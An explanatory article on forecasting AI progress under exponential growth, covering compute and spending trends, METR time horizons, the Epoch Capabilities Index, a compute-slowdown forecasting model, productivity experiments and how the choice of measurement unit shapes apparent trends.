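# Forecasting AI progress and its effects under exponential growth: how models are chosen, combined and reported

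## Drivers, responses and the series being forecast

Forecasting AI progress means estimating how some measured quantity, such as the ability of AI systems or the electricity they use, will change over the coming years. Forecasters usually start from the inputs to AI, above all computing power, because these have grown exponentially for years. They then estimate how that growth affects the quantity they are forecasting. Several curves often fit the past data about equally well and diverge only in later years.

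The world's largest AI data center is a simple example. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, measures data centers in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same computing power. The record was 100,000 in September 2024, 200,000 in February 2025 and 300,000 that June. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on November 5, 2026, gives 1.5 million. An exponential curve through the first and last of these figures doubles every 6.7 months. A logistic curve can pass through the same two points. It is S-shaped, starting out almost exponential, passing an inflection point at half its ceiling, and then leveling off. The ceiling here is set arbitrarily at 10 million.

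| Date | Record (H100 equivalents) | Exponential curve | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| February 2025 | 200,000 | 177,000 | 182,000 |
| June 2025 | 300,000 | 273,000 | 283,000 |
| November 2026 | 1,500,000 | 1,500,000 | 1,500,000 |
| November 2031 | | 760,000,000 | 9,900,000 |

The curves differ by less than 4% on the past dates, but five years later one is 77 times the other. A ceiling of 5 million or 20 million would fit the four records about as well, so the records do not establish what the ceiling is, or that there is one.

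Knowledge from outside the series helps more. Today's largest sites draw close to a gigawatt, which Epoch says is roughly what a million American homes need. With chips as efficient as today's, the exponential curve's figure for 2031 would require as much power as about 500 million such homes, several times the number in the United States. The first real test comes in January 2028, for which the exponential curve gives 6.3 million and the logistic curve 4.5 million. Epoch expects Meta's Hyperion site to have 3.7 million by then, though another site may hold the record.

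### Terms and scales

In that example, the horizontal axis showed only time. Many forecasts put a cause there instead. A *driver* is a quantity whose growth the forecaster believes causes the trend. The *response* is the quantity being forecast, treated as a function of the driver, and the *response function* is the rule that gives the level of the response for each level of the driver. Suppose that a test score rises by ten points whenever the computing power behind a model grows tenfold. Computing power is the driver, the score is the response, and "ten points per tenfold" is the response function, which is logarithmic. Other response functions are linear, power laws or S-shaped.

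Whether a quantity counts as a driver depends on what is being forecast. Computing power drives test scores but is itself a response to spending on chips. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) call models "compute-centric" if they project from processing power, hardware investment and training computation.

The choice of driver is an assumption, and it can be wrong. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the company's models had been improving about twice as fast as a year before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not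 the reason, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI's own contribution to the research. A forecast that used training compute as its only driver would not have predicted this acceleration.

*Doubling time* is the time an exponentially growing quantity takes to double. If the quantity multiplies by *g* each year, its doubling time in months is 12 × ln 2 / ln *g*, so a quantity that grows fivefold each year doubles every 5.2 months. The next table shows such a quantity over four years.

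| Year | Level | Added during the year | Base-10 logarithm of the level | Added to the logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | | 0.00 | |
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 25 | 20 | 1.40 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 125 | 100 | 2.10 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 625 | 500 | 2.80 | 0.70 |

Under exponential growth, a quantity rises by a larger amount each year, while its logarithm rises by a constant amount. A *logarithmic scale* spaces the numbers on a chart by their logarithms, so that equal distances stand for equal multiplications. For example, the step from 1 to 5 is as tall as the step from 125 to 625. On this scale, exponential growth appears as a straight line whose slope gives the growth rate. A line that bends downward shows a falling growth rate, and one that bends upward shows *superexponential* growth, in which the doubling time gets shorter.

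The logarithmic scale also makes errors look small. On a chart that runs from 1 to 10,000, a forecast that is off by a factor of two misses the actual value by about a thirteenth of the chart's height.

### Drivers: training compute and spending

*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Epoch AI estimates about 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4. According to its November 2026 figures, the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or roughly 10,000-fold in total. The cost of training has grown only 3.5-fold a year. Cheaper computation accounts for most of the difference. Since 2023, the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has risen about 49% a year, and 3.5 times 1.49 is 5.2, close to the fivefold growth in compute.

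The supply of chips grows more slowly still. Epoch AI finds that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. It sees some evidence that growth is slowing further, but the evidence is not statistically significant and may reflect only a lull between two generations of chips.

Spending is usually tracked through the capital expenditure of the largest cloud and internet companies, which covers warehouses and offices as well as data centers. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, adds up the filings of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft and finds more than $210 billion for the third quarter of 2026, 84% above the same quarter of 2025. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) reports $207 billion, up from $113 billion a year earlier, which is nearly the same growth rate. The four companies' guidance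 for all of 2026 adds up to $720–740 billion.

How fast spending grows depends on the period measured. Over the three years to early 2026, Epoch AI fits growth of about 70% a year to the cash expenditure of five companies, the same four plus Oracle, which means spending doubled roughly every 16 months. Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026) gives $359 billion for the four companies in 2025 and $31 billion a decade earlier, which implies average growth of only about 30% a year. The constant growth rate that seems to fit the data from 2023 onward is therefore higher than the rate in earlier years, and a forecast fitted to those earlier years would have been far too low.

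### Capabilities: time horizon and capability index

Computing power is measured in operations and spending in dollars, but AI ability has no natural unit, so researchers have had to construct their own. Most forecasts use one of two.

The first is the *time horizon*. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which an AI agent is predicted to succeed with a given probability, usually 50% or 80%. METR estimates it from a curve fitted to the agent's successes and failures. Agents usually finish tasks much faster than people do, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the agent works alone for two hours. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks lasting 90 minutes to three hours, it always solved about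 a third, always failed another third, and varied from run to run on the rest. In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated the horizon's doubling time since 2023 at 131 days.

A time horizon is specific to the tasks used to measure it. METR's tasks came mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer could score the results. A main contributor to METR's original study reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require an AI to operate a computer by sight.

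METR widened the set in a November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, describes the new tasks as much longer and more open-ended. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models do worse on tasks that need judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

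Company data support the same conclusion. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours on their own in October, up from 23% in March. That implies a 50% horizon of a few hours at most on real research, whereas METR warned as early as May that its task set could no longer reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes from such data that forecasts built on benchmark horizons badly overstate both what AI can do in practice and how fast that is growing. The OpenAI figures support his claim about current ability, but they are harder to interpret on growth, because a success rate that doubles in seven months does not translate directly into a doubling time for the horizon.

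The second construction is the *capability index*, which gives each AI model one score estimated from its results on many benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems, and a single benchmark can no longer distinguish between models once the best of them solve nearly everything. An index avoids this by linking older, easier tests to newer, harder ones. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) in September 2026 with 166 points, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. The best score has risen linearly, by 14 points a year, since the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before they answer) appeared in September 2024. For models without reasoning training, the rate is 6 points a year. The index rises linearly over much the same period in which the time horizon rises exponentially, so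 the apparent shape of AI progress depends on the unit used to measure it.

### Impact series

An *impact series* is a record over time of an effect of AI, such as electricity use, adoption or incidents. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that AI computing worldwide drew tens of gigawatts in July 2026, comparable to New York state's power use. Electricity use closely follows its driver because every chip in use needs power.

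Adoption follows the chips much less closely. In April 2026, 4% of new mathematics preprints on the arXiv server acknowledged the use of AI; in August, 25% did. The share multiplied by six in four months, but it cannot do so again, because that would take it past 150%. Since no share can exceed 100%, a forecaster can rule out a lasting exponential before looking at any data. Another weakness, typical of such series, is that this one counts acknowledgments, so some of the rise may come from mathematicians who already used AI and began to mention it.

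Cyber incidents can stay flat while AI capability rises. Epoch AI and the polling firm Ipsos asked American adults in June and again in September 2026 whether they had experienced cyber incidents, and found no detectable increase since the launch of Claude Fable 5. Two polls three months apart would miss a small change, and these did not cover attacks on companies. Still, anyone forecasting harm from a capability trend has to specify a response function, which describes how harm changes with capability, and cannot assume that harm grows as fast as capability.

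### Two kinds of uncertainty

*Parameter uncertainty* is uncertainty about the numbers in a model, assuming its form is right. For example, Epoch's growth rate for training compute has a 90% confidence interval of four to six times a year, which over five years becomes a 1,000-fold to 7,800-fold increase. That range includes only exponential paths. *Model-choice uncertainty* is uncertainty about which form is right, as with the two data-center curves.

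An ordinary confidence interval is calculated for one form of curve and contains the parameter values that are reasonably compatible with the data. It therefore does not widen to allow for the chance that this form is wrong.

Forecasts based on the time horizon can depend much more on the assumed shape of the trend than on uncertainty in the measurements. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis to account for uncertainty in how long people take on each task. Individual models' horizons were sensitive to this change, but the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variant. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has a model in which each successive doubling of the horizon can become easier or harder than the last. The METR researcher who described the short horizons for computer use notes that this one setting can move the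 arrival of a fully automated programmer anywhere from 2028 to 2050, and that there is little data to determine its value.

The acceleration at Anthropic raises the same problem. METR measured it on Anthropic's own version of the ECI and estimated that scores have risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This estimate describes a line that becomes steeper at one date, and the interval does not account for a possible jump in scores. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) redrew the graph with a one-time jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a line 1.63 times as steep as before. The commenter reports that this also fits quite well, but that a jump alone does not. The choice matters for a forecast because a jump adds points only once, while a steeper line adds more every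 year.

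## What exponential growth in a driver does to the response

When a driver grows exponentially, the response need not. Its path over time depends on the response function, and for the most common functions a line of algebra is enough to derive it. Write the driver as

D(t) = D₀ · e^(gt)

where D₀ is its level at the start, *t* is the time in years and *g* is the growth rate. The growth rate here is the natural logarithm of the yearly multiplier. For a driver that grows fivefold a year, as training compute has, *g* is ln 5, or about 1.61.

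### Four response functions

A linear response function, R = kD, multiplies the driver by a constant. If the driver grows as D = D₀ · e^(gt), then R = kD₀ · e^(gt), so the response grows exponentially at the same rate. Electricity use, for example, is roughly proportional to the computing power in use.

Under a power law, R = kD^a, the response is proportional to e^(agt), so it still grows exponentially, but at the rate *ag*. With an exponent of ½ (a square-root law), the response takes twice as long to double as the driver does. It doubles faster than the driver when the exponent is above 1.

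A logarithmic response function is R = c + b · log₁₀ D, where R is the response, D is the driver, and *b* is the gain in R for each tenfold rise in D. An exponentially growing driver takes the same time for every tenfold rise, so the response gains the same amount each year and follows a straight line over time.

The last function is S-shaped in the logarithm of the driver: R = L / (1 + (M/D)^s). *L* is the ceiling, *M* is the level of the driver at which the response reaches half the ceiling, and *s* sets the steepness. If the driver reaches *M* at time *T*, then (M/D)^s equals e^(−sg(t − T)), so the response follows an ordinary logistic curve in time.

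| Response function | Formula | Path over time | After three years, driver grows 5x a year | After three years, driver's growth rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | R = kD | Exponential at rate g | 125 times the start | 11 times the start |
| Power law, a = ½ | R = kD^a | Exponential at rate ag | 11 times the start | 3.3 times the start |
| Logarithmic | R = c + b · log₁₀ D | Straight line | Gain of 2.1b | Gain of 1.05b |
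| Logistic in log D, s = ½ | R = L / (1 + (M/D)^s) | S-curve | From 10% to 55% of the ceiling | From 10% to 27% of the ceiling |

A driver that grows fivefold per period is 5³ = 125 times higher after three periods. A response proportional to the driver's square root would then be about 11 times higher. A test score that gains ten points for each tenfold increase in the driver would gain 21 points, because the base-10 logarithm of 125 is about 2.1.

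If the growth rate *g* is halved, the driver grows 2.24-fold a year instead of fivefold, and its doubling time rises from 5.2 months to 10.3. After three years, the driver and every response in the table are only where they would have been after 18 months at the original rate. The linear response is then an eleventh of what it would have been after three years at the original rate, the square-root response is about three tenths, and the logarithmic response has made half the gain.

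The slowdown doubles the waiting time for all four, so distant milestones slip by more years than near ones. A milestone that was two years away is now four years away, and one that was five years away is now ten. If the slowdown begins later, only the part of the wait after it begins doubles.

In records of AI's effects, a constant added to a linear response can make steady exponential growth look like acceleration. Suppose a total consists of 100 units that have nothing to do with AI and one unit that grows fivefold a year. Over four years the total goes from 101 to 105, 125, 225 and 725. Its yearly growth rises from 4% to 222%, although the AI part grows fivefold every year.

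### Linear in what?

The phrase "a linear model" is ambiguous unless the forecaster says what the response is linear in. Suppose a response is 10 when the driver is 1, and 20 a year later, when the driver is 5. The driver keeps growing fivefold a year and reaches 125 two years after that. If the response is linear in the driver, it is then 320. If it is linear in the driver's logarithm, it is 40, because it gains 10 for each fivefold rise. A power law, which is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, gives 80. All three models fit both past points exactly, and someone could reasonably call any of them linear.

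Epoch AI's trend for the capability index, 14 points a year, is linear in time. When training compute grows fivefold in a year, its base-10 logarithm rises by 0.7, so the trend is also linear in the logarithm of compute, at 20 points per tenfold increase. The trend is far from linear in compute itself. If it were linear, a gain of 14 points one year would be followed by gains of 70 and 350 in the next two.

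### The time horizon as a power law of compute

Any two exponential series are related by a power law. If one grows at rate *h* and the other at rate *g*, eliminating time from their formulas shows that the first is proportional to the second raised to the power *h/g*. For example, a time horizon that doubles every 131 days and training compute that doubles every 158 days give an exponent of 1.2. The same algebra works for unrelated series, so the fit alone cannot show that growth in compute causes growth in the time horizon.

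Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, supply a causal model. It has two equations:

Y = F(A · C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

*Y* is METR's 50% time horizon and *C* is training compute. *A* measures the quality of algorithms as a multiplier on compute, so a method that gets the same result from half the operations doubles *A*. In the first equation, the horizon depends on the product of *A* and *C*, often called effective compute, through an unknown smooth function *F*. The second equation describes how algorithms improve. *E* is the compute a developer uses for experiments. The exponent λ sets how much more progress comes from more experiments. The exponent β is positive, so each further percent improvement is harder to find as algorithms get better.

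From the first equation, the horizon's growth rate equals the sum of the growth rates of compute and algorithms, multiplied by an elasticity. The elasticity is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and algorithms stay the same.

Dividing the second equation by *A* shows that algorithms improve at a rate proportional to E^λ / A^β. That rate is constant only if the numerator and denominator grow equally fast, which requires algorithms to improve at λ/β times the growth rate of experimental compute. If algorithms improve more slowly, the fraction rises and their improvement speeds up. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that this adjustment has a half-life of months while compute keeps growing as fast as it has, and they ignore it.

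They then assume that training and experiments each take a fixed share of a developer's research compute. The result is

growth of horizon = elasticity × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute

Both growth rates in this formula were roughly constant between 2019 and 2025, so the elasticity must have been roughly constant too. Only a power law has a constant elasticity. If *F* had been logarithmic, for example, the horizon would have grown linearly while compute grew exponentially. With a constant elasticity, if research compute grows half as fast, the horizon also grows half as fast.

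The conclusion depends on how constant the two growth rates were. Whitfill and colleagues estimated OpenAI's research compute by reconstructing its spending from tax filings and Epoch AI's data, then converting dollars into operations. The conversion took some guesswork about which chips the company used, how fully it used them and at what price. Epoch AI has since found strong evidence that the logarithm of METR's horizon has grown at an increasing rate since 2023, rather than along a single straight line. Training compute shows no matching acceleration over the same years. Either the elasticity has risen or something other than compute has pushed the horizon up, and the model allows for neither.

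#### The test on two model families

If the elasticity is constant, then among models built with the same algorithms in different sizes, the logarithm of the horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute, with the same slope in every family. This prediction does not depend on dates. Whitfill and colleagues tested it on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, which both come in several sizes. They measured the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and otherwise inferred horizons from benchmark scores, which gave them 30 data points.

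Whitfill and colleagues fitted one slope to all the points and allowed a separate starting level for each combination of model family and benchmark. The slope explained 90.6% of the variation that the starting levels did not (a shared-slope R² of 0.906). The points leveled off somewhat at the top, possibly because Meta trained all sizes of Llama on the same body of text, so the ratio of text to model size, and with it the efficiency of training, varied across sizes. They therefore replaced each model's actual compute with the smallest amount that could have reached the same training loss, a standard measure of prediction error, which raised R² to 0.949.

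These values are high, but they are weaker evidence for the shape of the curve than they seem, because horizons rise with model size in every family and almost any smoothly rising curve would fit so few sizes well. When Whitfill and colleagues let the elasticity change with compute, the fit improved again, to 0.972, and the elasticity fell as compute grew. They call the evidence broadly consistent with the theory but not decisive, since it comes from only two model families. It covers about four orders of magnitude of compute, but the largest models tested used far less compute than today's largest training runs.

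#### The forecast

To turn the model into a forecast, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's projection of its spending on compute up to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that chips would keep getting cheaper at the past rate. Under these assumptions, compute grows at about its old pace until 2028 and more slowly after.

The first AI with a one-month horizon at 50% reliability would arrive in 2029 under the simple trend and in 2033 under the model, because the last year of growth at the old pace takes roughly five years at the new, slower one. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. An AI system's 80% horizon is always shorter than its 50% horizon, so it takes longer to reach one month, and more of that time falls in the slow period.

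The delays are longer if returns to compute diminish. In the version with a falling elasticity, a one-week horizon at a 50% success rate arrives seven years late instead of two. The calendar dates are out of date because they assume a horizon that doubles every seven months. METR's later estimate of 131 days would make both the trend date and the model date earlier. The delays, and how they lengthen for harder milestones, are more useful than the dates.

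#### The assumption that compute limits research

In the second equation, experiments are the only input to better algorithms, and neither human nor AI researchers are included. Whitfill and colleagues call this assumption contestable and point out that it rules out AI speeding up AI research, a possibility Whitfill considered in a July 2026 note for METR.

How much the assumption matters depends on what replaces it. With human researchers as a second input, and OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving the growth of compute cuts the growth of the horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. Algorithms still depend partly on compute in this version. If they instead improved at their old pace regardless of compute, halving its growth would cut the growth of the horizon by only about a quarter. This is because Whitfill and colleagues use a value of about 0.95 for λ/β, which means that algorithms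 contribute nearly as much to growth as training compute does. The largest open question in the forecast is therefore whether algorithmic progress depends on running more experiments.

### OpenAI's compute plans since the forecast

The spending projection behind the forecast is more than a year old, and OpenAI's plans have changed since. In February 2026 the company gave investors a target of about $600 billion for compute by 2030. In July, Hess (2026, *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*) reported an increase to $750 billion. Stan (2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*) describes a company presentation from the same month, first reported by the Financial Times, that shows about $856 billion for computing power and infrastructure between 2026 and 2030. Stan cautions that the February target may have covered fewer kinds of spending,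 which may explain part of the 43% difference between $600 billion and $856 billion.

A larger total changes the forecast only modestly because the model uses growth rates. If the whole 43% were real and spread evenly over the years, later growth rates would not change, and the horizon would be up to 43% longer at each date, or at most about half a doubling.

Even the larger plan implies a slowdown. For OpenAI's spending to grow 3.5-fold a year, Epoch AI's rate for training costs, and total $856 billion over five years, it would have to rise from about $4 billion in 2026 to about $610 billion in 2030. Both figures are implausible. According to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026), the company is on track to spend $45 billion more than it takes in during 2026, with computing capacity as a major cost. The July presentation, as Stan reports it, projects revenue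 of $350 billion for 2030. Planned spending must therefore start far above $4 billion and grow far more slowly than 3.5-fold a year.

The plan also includes computing power for serving users, but the model's input is research compute alone, and the two can grow at different rates. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presents estimates of how the largest developers divide their compute among research, training and use. Those estimates would be a better input than a company's total budget.

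Political opposition could also delay the data centers OpenAI has planned. After candidates critical of data centers did well in the US midterm elections, the company's chief global affairs officer said some projects might face delays, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI announces changes to how it handles data centres amid outcry*. Local opposition had already disrupted at least 45 projects across the industry in the second quarter of 2026. A day later, OpenAI's finance chief said the expansion would go ahead, as The Indian Express' *OpenAI to press ahead with data-center expansion despite midterm sweep* reports. Neither executive gave a figure that a forecaster could use, but a delay would add to the slowdown already in the plan.

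### Merali's experiments on productivity

A time horizon describes what an AI system can do on its own. The Yale economist Ali Merali ran two experiments to measure what people get done with AI models of different sizes. In both, Merali randomly assigned professionals to one of 13 models or to a control group without AI. Random assignment separates the model's effect from the user's skill, which is hard to do with data from ordinary workplaces.

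In the older experiment, reported in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024), 300 professional translators worked on short texts. Each tenfold increase in a model's training compute was associated with 12.3% faster completion and 16.1% higher earnings per minute, which reflect both speed and bonuses for quality. Translators who had been slow on a first task without AI saved 21.1% of their time per tenfold increase, compared with 4.9% for those who had been fast.

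The newer experiment, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025), had more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers do longer tasks, which took about 26 minutes on average. Some tasks needed only analysis and writing, and others also required outside tools such as spreadsheets. The table gives the main estimates from both experiments. A standard error measures how far an estimate is likely to be off by chance, and a 95% confidence interval reaches about two standard errors to either side.

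| Experiment | Response | Change per tenfold compute | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, 2024 | Earnings per minute, with bonuses | +$0.192 | $0.076 |
| Translation, 2024 | Grade, on a seven-point scale | +0.25 | 0.03 |
| Consulting, data and management, 2025 | Natural logarithm of time per task | −0.061 | 0.059 |
| Consulting, data and management, 2025 | Earnings per minute, with bonuses | +$0.22 | $0.21 |
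| Same, analysis and writing tasks only | Grade of a person working with AI | −0.03 | 0.15 |
| Same, analysis and writing tasks only | Grade of the AI working alone | +0.51 | 0.16 |

The translation result is fairly solid. Relative to average earnings of $1.18 a minute, the 95% interval for the earnings gain is about 4% to 29% per tenfold increase in compute. Merali reports a p-value of 0.001, but the estimate and its standard error imply a value near 0.01, which is weaker evidence but still significant. The models spanned only slightly more than two orders of magnitude of compute, and none is newer than 2024.

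The result for consultants, analysts and managers is much weaker. Merali presents it as a scaling law, with a coefficient of −0.061, or about 6% less time for each tenfold increase in compute. But the 95% interval runs from 16% less time to 6% more, so the data do not rule out that compute has no effect. The evidence is stronger for model release dates, where each year of progress was associated with 8% less time (p ≈ 0.04).

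Merali combines the two estimates to divide progress between compute and algorithms. Compute grew about sixfold a year in the sample, which at 6% per tenfold increase accounts for 4.8 of the 8.3 percentage points saved each year, or about 58%. Merali attributes the remaining 3.5 points, about 42%, to better algorithms. This split is more precise than the data allow, because the compute estimate is so uncertain that compute's share could be below zero or above 100%. The two regressions also cover different people. The regression on compute includes only AI users, while the one on release dates also includes the control group and treats its members as if they had used a model from November 2022. Part of the progress it measures may therefore be the difference between having AI and not having it.

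The two bottom rows of the table compare grades for AI working alone with grades for people using the same models. When the AI worked alone, grades rose by half a point for each tenfold increase in the driver, and the best models scored above 6 out of 7. When people used the models, grades stayed at about 4.35 regardless of the model, because people improved the drafts of weak models but made those of strong models worse. Grades therefore responded logarithmically to the driver in the first case and did not respond in the second, so a forecast of what offices will produce cannot simply use the response function measured for the AI alone. However, the participants used a plain chat window with few tools, so the finding may not apply to systems that do the whole task themselves.

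Merali writes that the quality of AI working alone "scales linearly with compute," but the regression uses the logarithm of compute. If quality were linear in compute itself, each tenfold increase in compute would add ten times as many points as the one before, and grades would exceed the top of the scale almost immediately.

### Forecasting on the driver or on the calendar

A forecaster can plot a response against time and extend the line, or plot it against the driver and extend both the line and the driver. The two methods are linked by the chain rule of calculus:

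change in response per year = change in response per unit of ln D × *g*

A trend fitted to dates estimates only the product on the right. As long as *g* stays the same, that is enough to forecast with, and the two methods agree. If *g* changes, the trend fitted to dates still reflects the old value, while the forecast based on the driver adjusts.

Past data alone often cannot show which method is better. If compute has grown at a constant rate, its logarithm rises linearly with time, and no regression can separate the effect of compute from that of anything else that improved steadily over the same years. Separating them requires models from the same period with different amounts of compute. The Llama and Qwen families allow this comparison, as do Merali's randomly assigned models.

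Merali has used both methods. The 2024 paper starts from a forecast that models trained with 10³⁰ operations will exist by 2030, derives the productivity gain from that amount of compute, and projects 6.9% higher US productivity over ten years. The 2025 paper projects about 20% by extending the 8% yearly saving along the calendar, so its result would not change if compute stopped growing. Most of the difference comes from the 2025 paper's higher starting point, an 81% gain in earnings per minute from using AI at all. That percentage is relative to the regression's constant, $0.69, which represents one reference group of tasks. Relative to the control group's plain average of $0.98, the gain is about 50%, which would lower the 2025 projection to about 14%.

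There are good reasons to expect the driver's growth to slow. Epoch AI points out that top developers' compute has grown faster than the world's total because they have taken a growing share of it. A developer whose compute grows fivefold a year while the total grows 2.5-fold doubles its share every year, so a tenth of the total would become four fifths within three years. After that, its compute could grow only as fast as the total. Growth from longer training runs may also end. Epoch AI finds that the length of runs has grown 1.4-fold a year and that runs of more than about nine months are not worthwhile. The longest runs would reach that limit around 2027. If runs stopped getting longer, training compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold, unless developers added chips faster.

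The next table shows the effect if growth in training compute slows to 2.5-fold a year, the current rate for newly sold chips. It uses the two response functions derived above: an index that rises 20 points per tenfold increase in compute, and a horizon that grows with compute to the power 1.2.

| Change over three years | Calendar trend | On the driver, compute grows 5x a year | On the driver, compute grows 2.5x a year |
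|---|---|---|---|
| Capability index | +42 points | +42 points | +24 points |
| Time horizon | 330-fold | 330-fold | 27-fold |

The last column is a pessimistic case because it is based on the assumption that all past progress came from compute. If algorithms keep improving at their own pace, the result lies between the last two columns.

The choice of axis also affects how a forecaster interprets a surprising new model. Anthropic's Mythos was above the trend over time, which looked like the start of an acceleration. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that an unusually large jump in training compute could also explain this, and that such a jump may not be sustainable. If compute is the explanation, Mythos would be above the trend when plotted against date but close to it when plotted against compute, and the forecast for its successors would not change.

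Forecasting from the driver requires a forecast of the driver itself. Epoch AI's interval for growth in training compute, four to six times a year, becomes a range of 64-fold to 216-fold over three years. Under the logarithmic function, the capability index rises by 36 to 47 points, a narrow range. Under the power law, the time horizon grows by about 150-fold to 630-fold. Algorithmic progress is even harder to project. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that it multiplies the value of compute by 3.5 each year, with a 95% interval of 1.9 to 37.

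## How the unit of measurement decides the shape of the curve

The same range of future compute gives a narrow forecast for the capability index and a very wide one for the time horizon because the two measures use different units. Each measure is the output of a further response function, which converts what an AI system can do into a score. A chart of scores over time therefore combines two functions, one from the driver to ability and one from ability to the score.

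### The same progress on three scales

The statistical model behind the Epoch Capabilities Index spells out the function from ability to score. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, assume that an AI model's score on a benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the difficulty. Ho and colleagues estimated all these numbers together from 1,324 scores covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Scores from models tested on both an easy and a hard benchmark put the two on the same scale, and the calculation uses no dates or compute figures. The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, and Epoch AI chose them for the published index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5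 has 150.

Ho and colleagues also compared capability with METR's time horizons. The logarithm of the horizon rose roughly linearly with capability (R² of 0.85), which gives the conversion

horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

The next table applies it to three OpenAI models and gives the score each would get on an imaginary test with a difficulty of 2 and an α of 4.

| AI model | Score on the imaginary test | Capability | Horizon from the formula |
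|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 17% | 1.60 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | 75% | 2.28 | 46 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 93% | 2.65 | 181 minutes |

The three columns describe the same models, but which improvement is larger depends on the unit. Test scores rose 58 points from GPT-4 to o1 and only 18 from o1 to GPT-5. The first step is also nearly twice the second when measured in capability, but the second is three times the first when measured in minutes.

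The index's linear rise and the time horizon's exponential rise are therefore largely the same progress measured in different units. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of the horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double 2.8 times a year, or once every 130 days, which is close to METR's own estimate of 131 days. The match is partly luck, since the two trends cover different periods.

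The choice of unit also affects how a published forecast reads. Ho and colleagues estimated that the best models gain 0.55 units of capability a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). Over three years that is 1.65 units (1.35 to 2.0), about three times the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The conversion formula turns the same forecast into a 440-fold longer horizon (about 150-fold to 1,700-fold), which would probably alarm a reader who found the first version dull.

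### Whether either scale is the right one

Epoch AI describes its index as linear, meaning that a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. It adds that other things people care about may not change linearly with the index. Some critics argue that there is no special reason to think either the index or the time horizon shows the true shape of progress.

For the index, the argument follows from the formula. Define a new measure of capability, H = e^C, and a matching measure of difficulty, K = e^D. The formula then becomes

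score = 1 / (1 + (K/H)^α)

The *C* and *H* versions of the formula predict the same score for every model on every benchmark, so no benchmark result can favor one over the other. But if *C* rises linearly, *H* rises exponentially. The index looks linear because its designers wrote the formula with a difference instead of a ratio, which is a convention.

The time horizon does not fully solve this problem, even though a minute is a real unit. Minutes of human work measure task length, and ability need not be proportional to task length. METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours and its successor, Opus 4.6, at about twelve. If ability were proportional to hours, that single update would have been a bigger advance than all earlier progress in AI combined, which hardly anyone believes. The critics suggest that each equal step in difficulty multiplies the time people need, so steady progress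 in difficulty looks exponential when measured in minutes.

The time people take to complete a task varies by large factors with skill and experience. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), which introduced METR's measure, reports that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's code as its maintainers did. The length of a task therefore depends on whom METR times. If the difference were a constant factor across tasks, it would shift every horizon without changing the doubling time.

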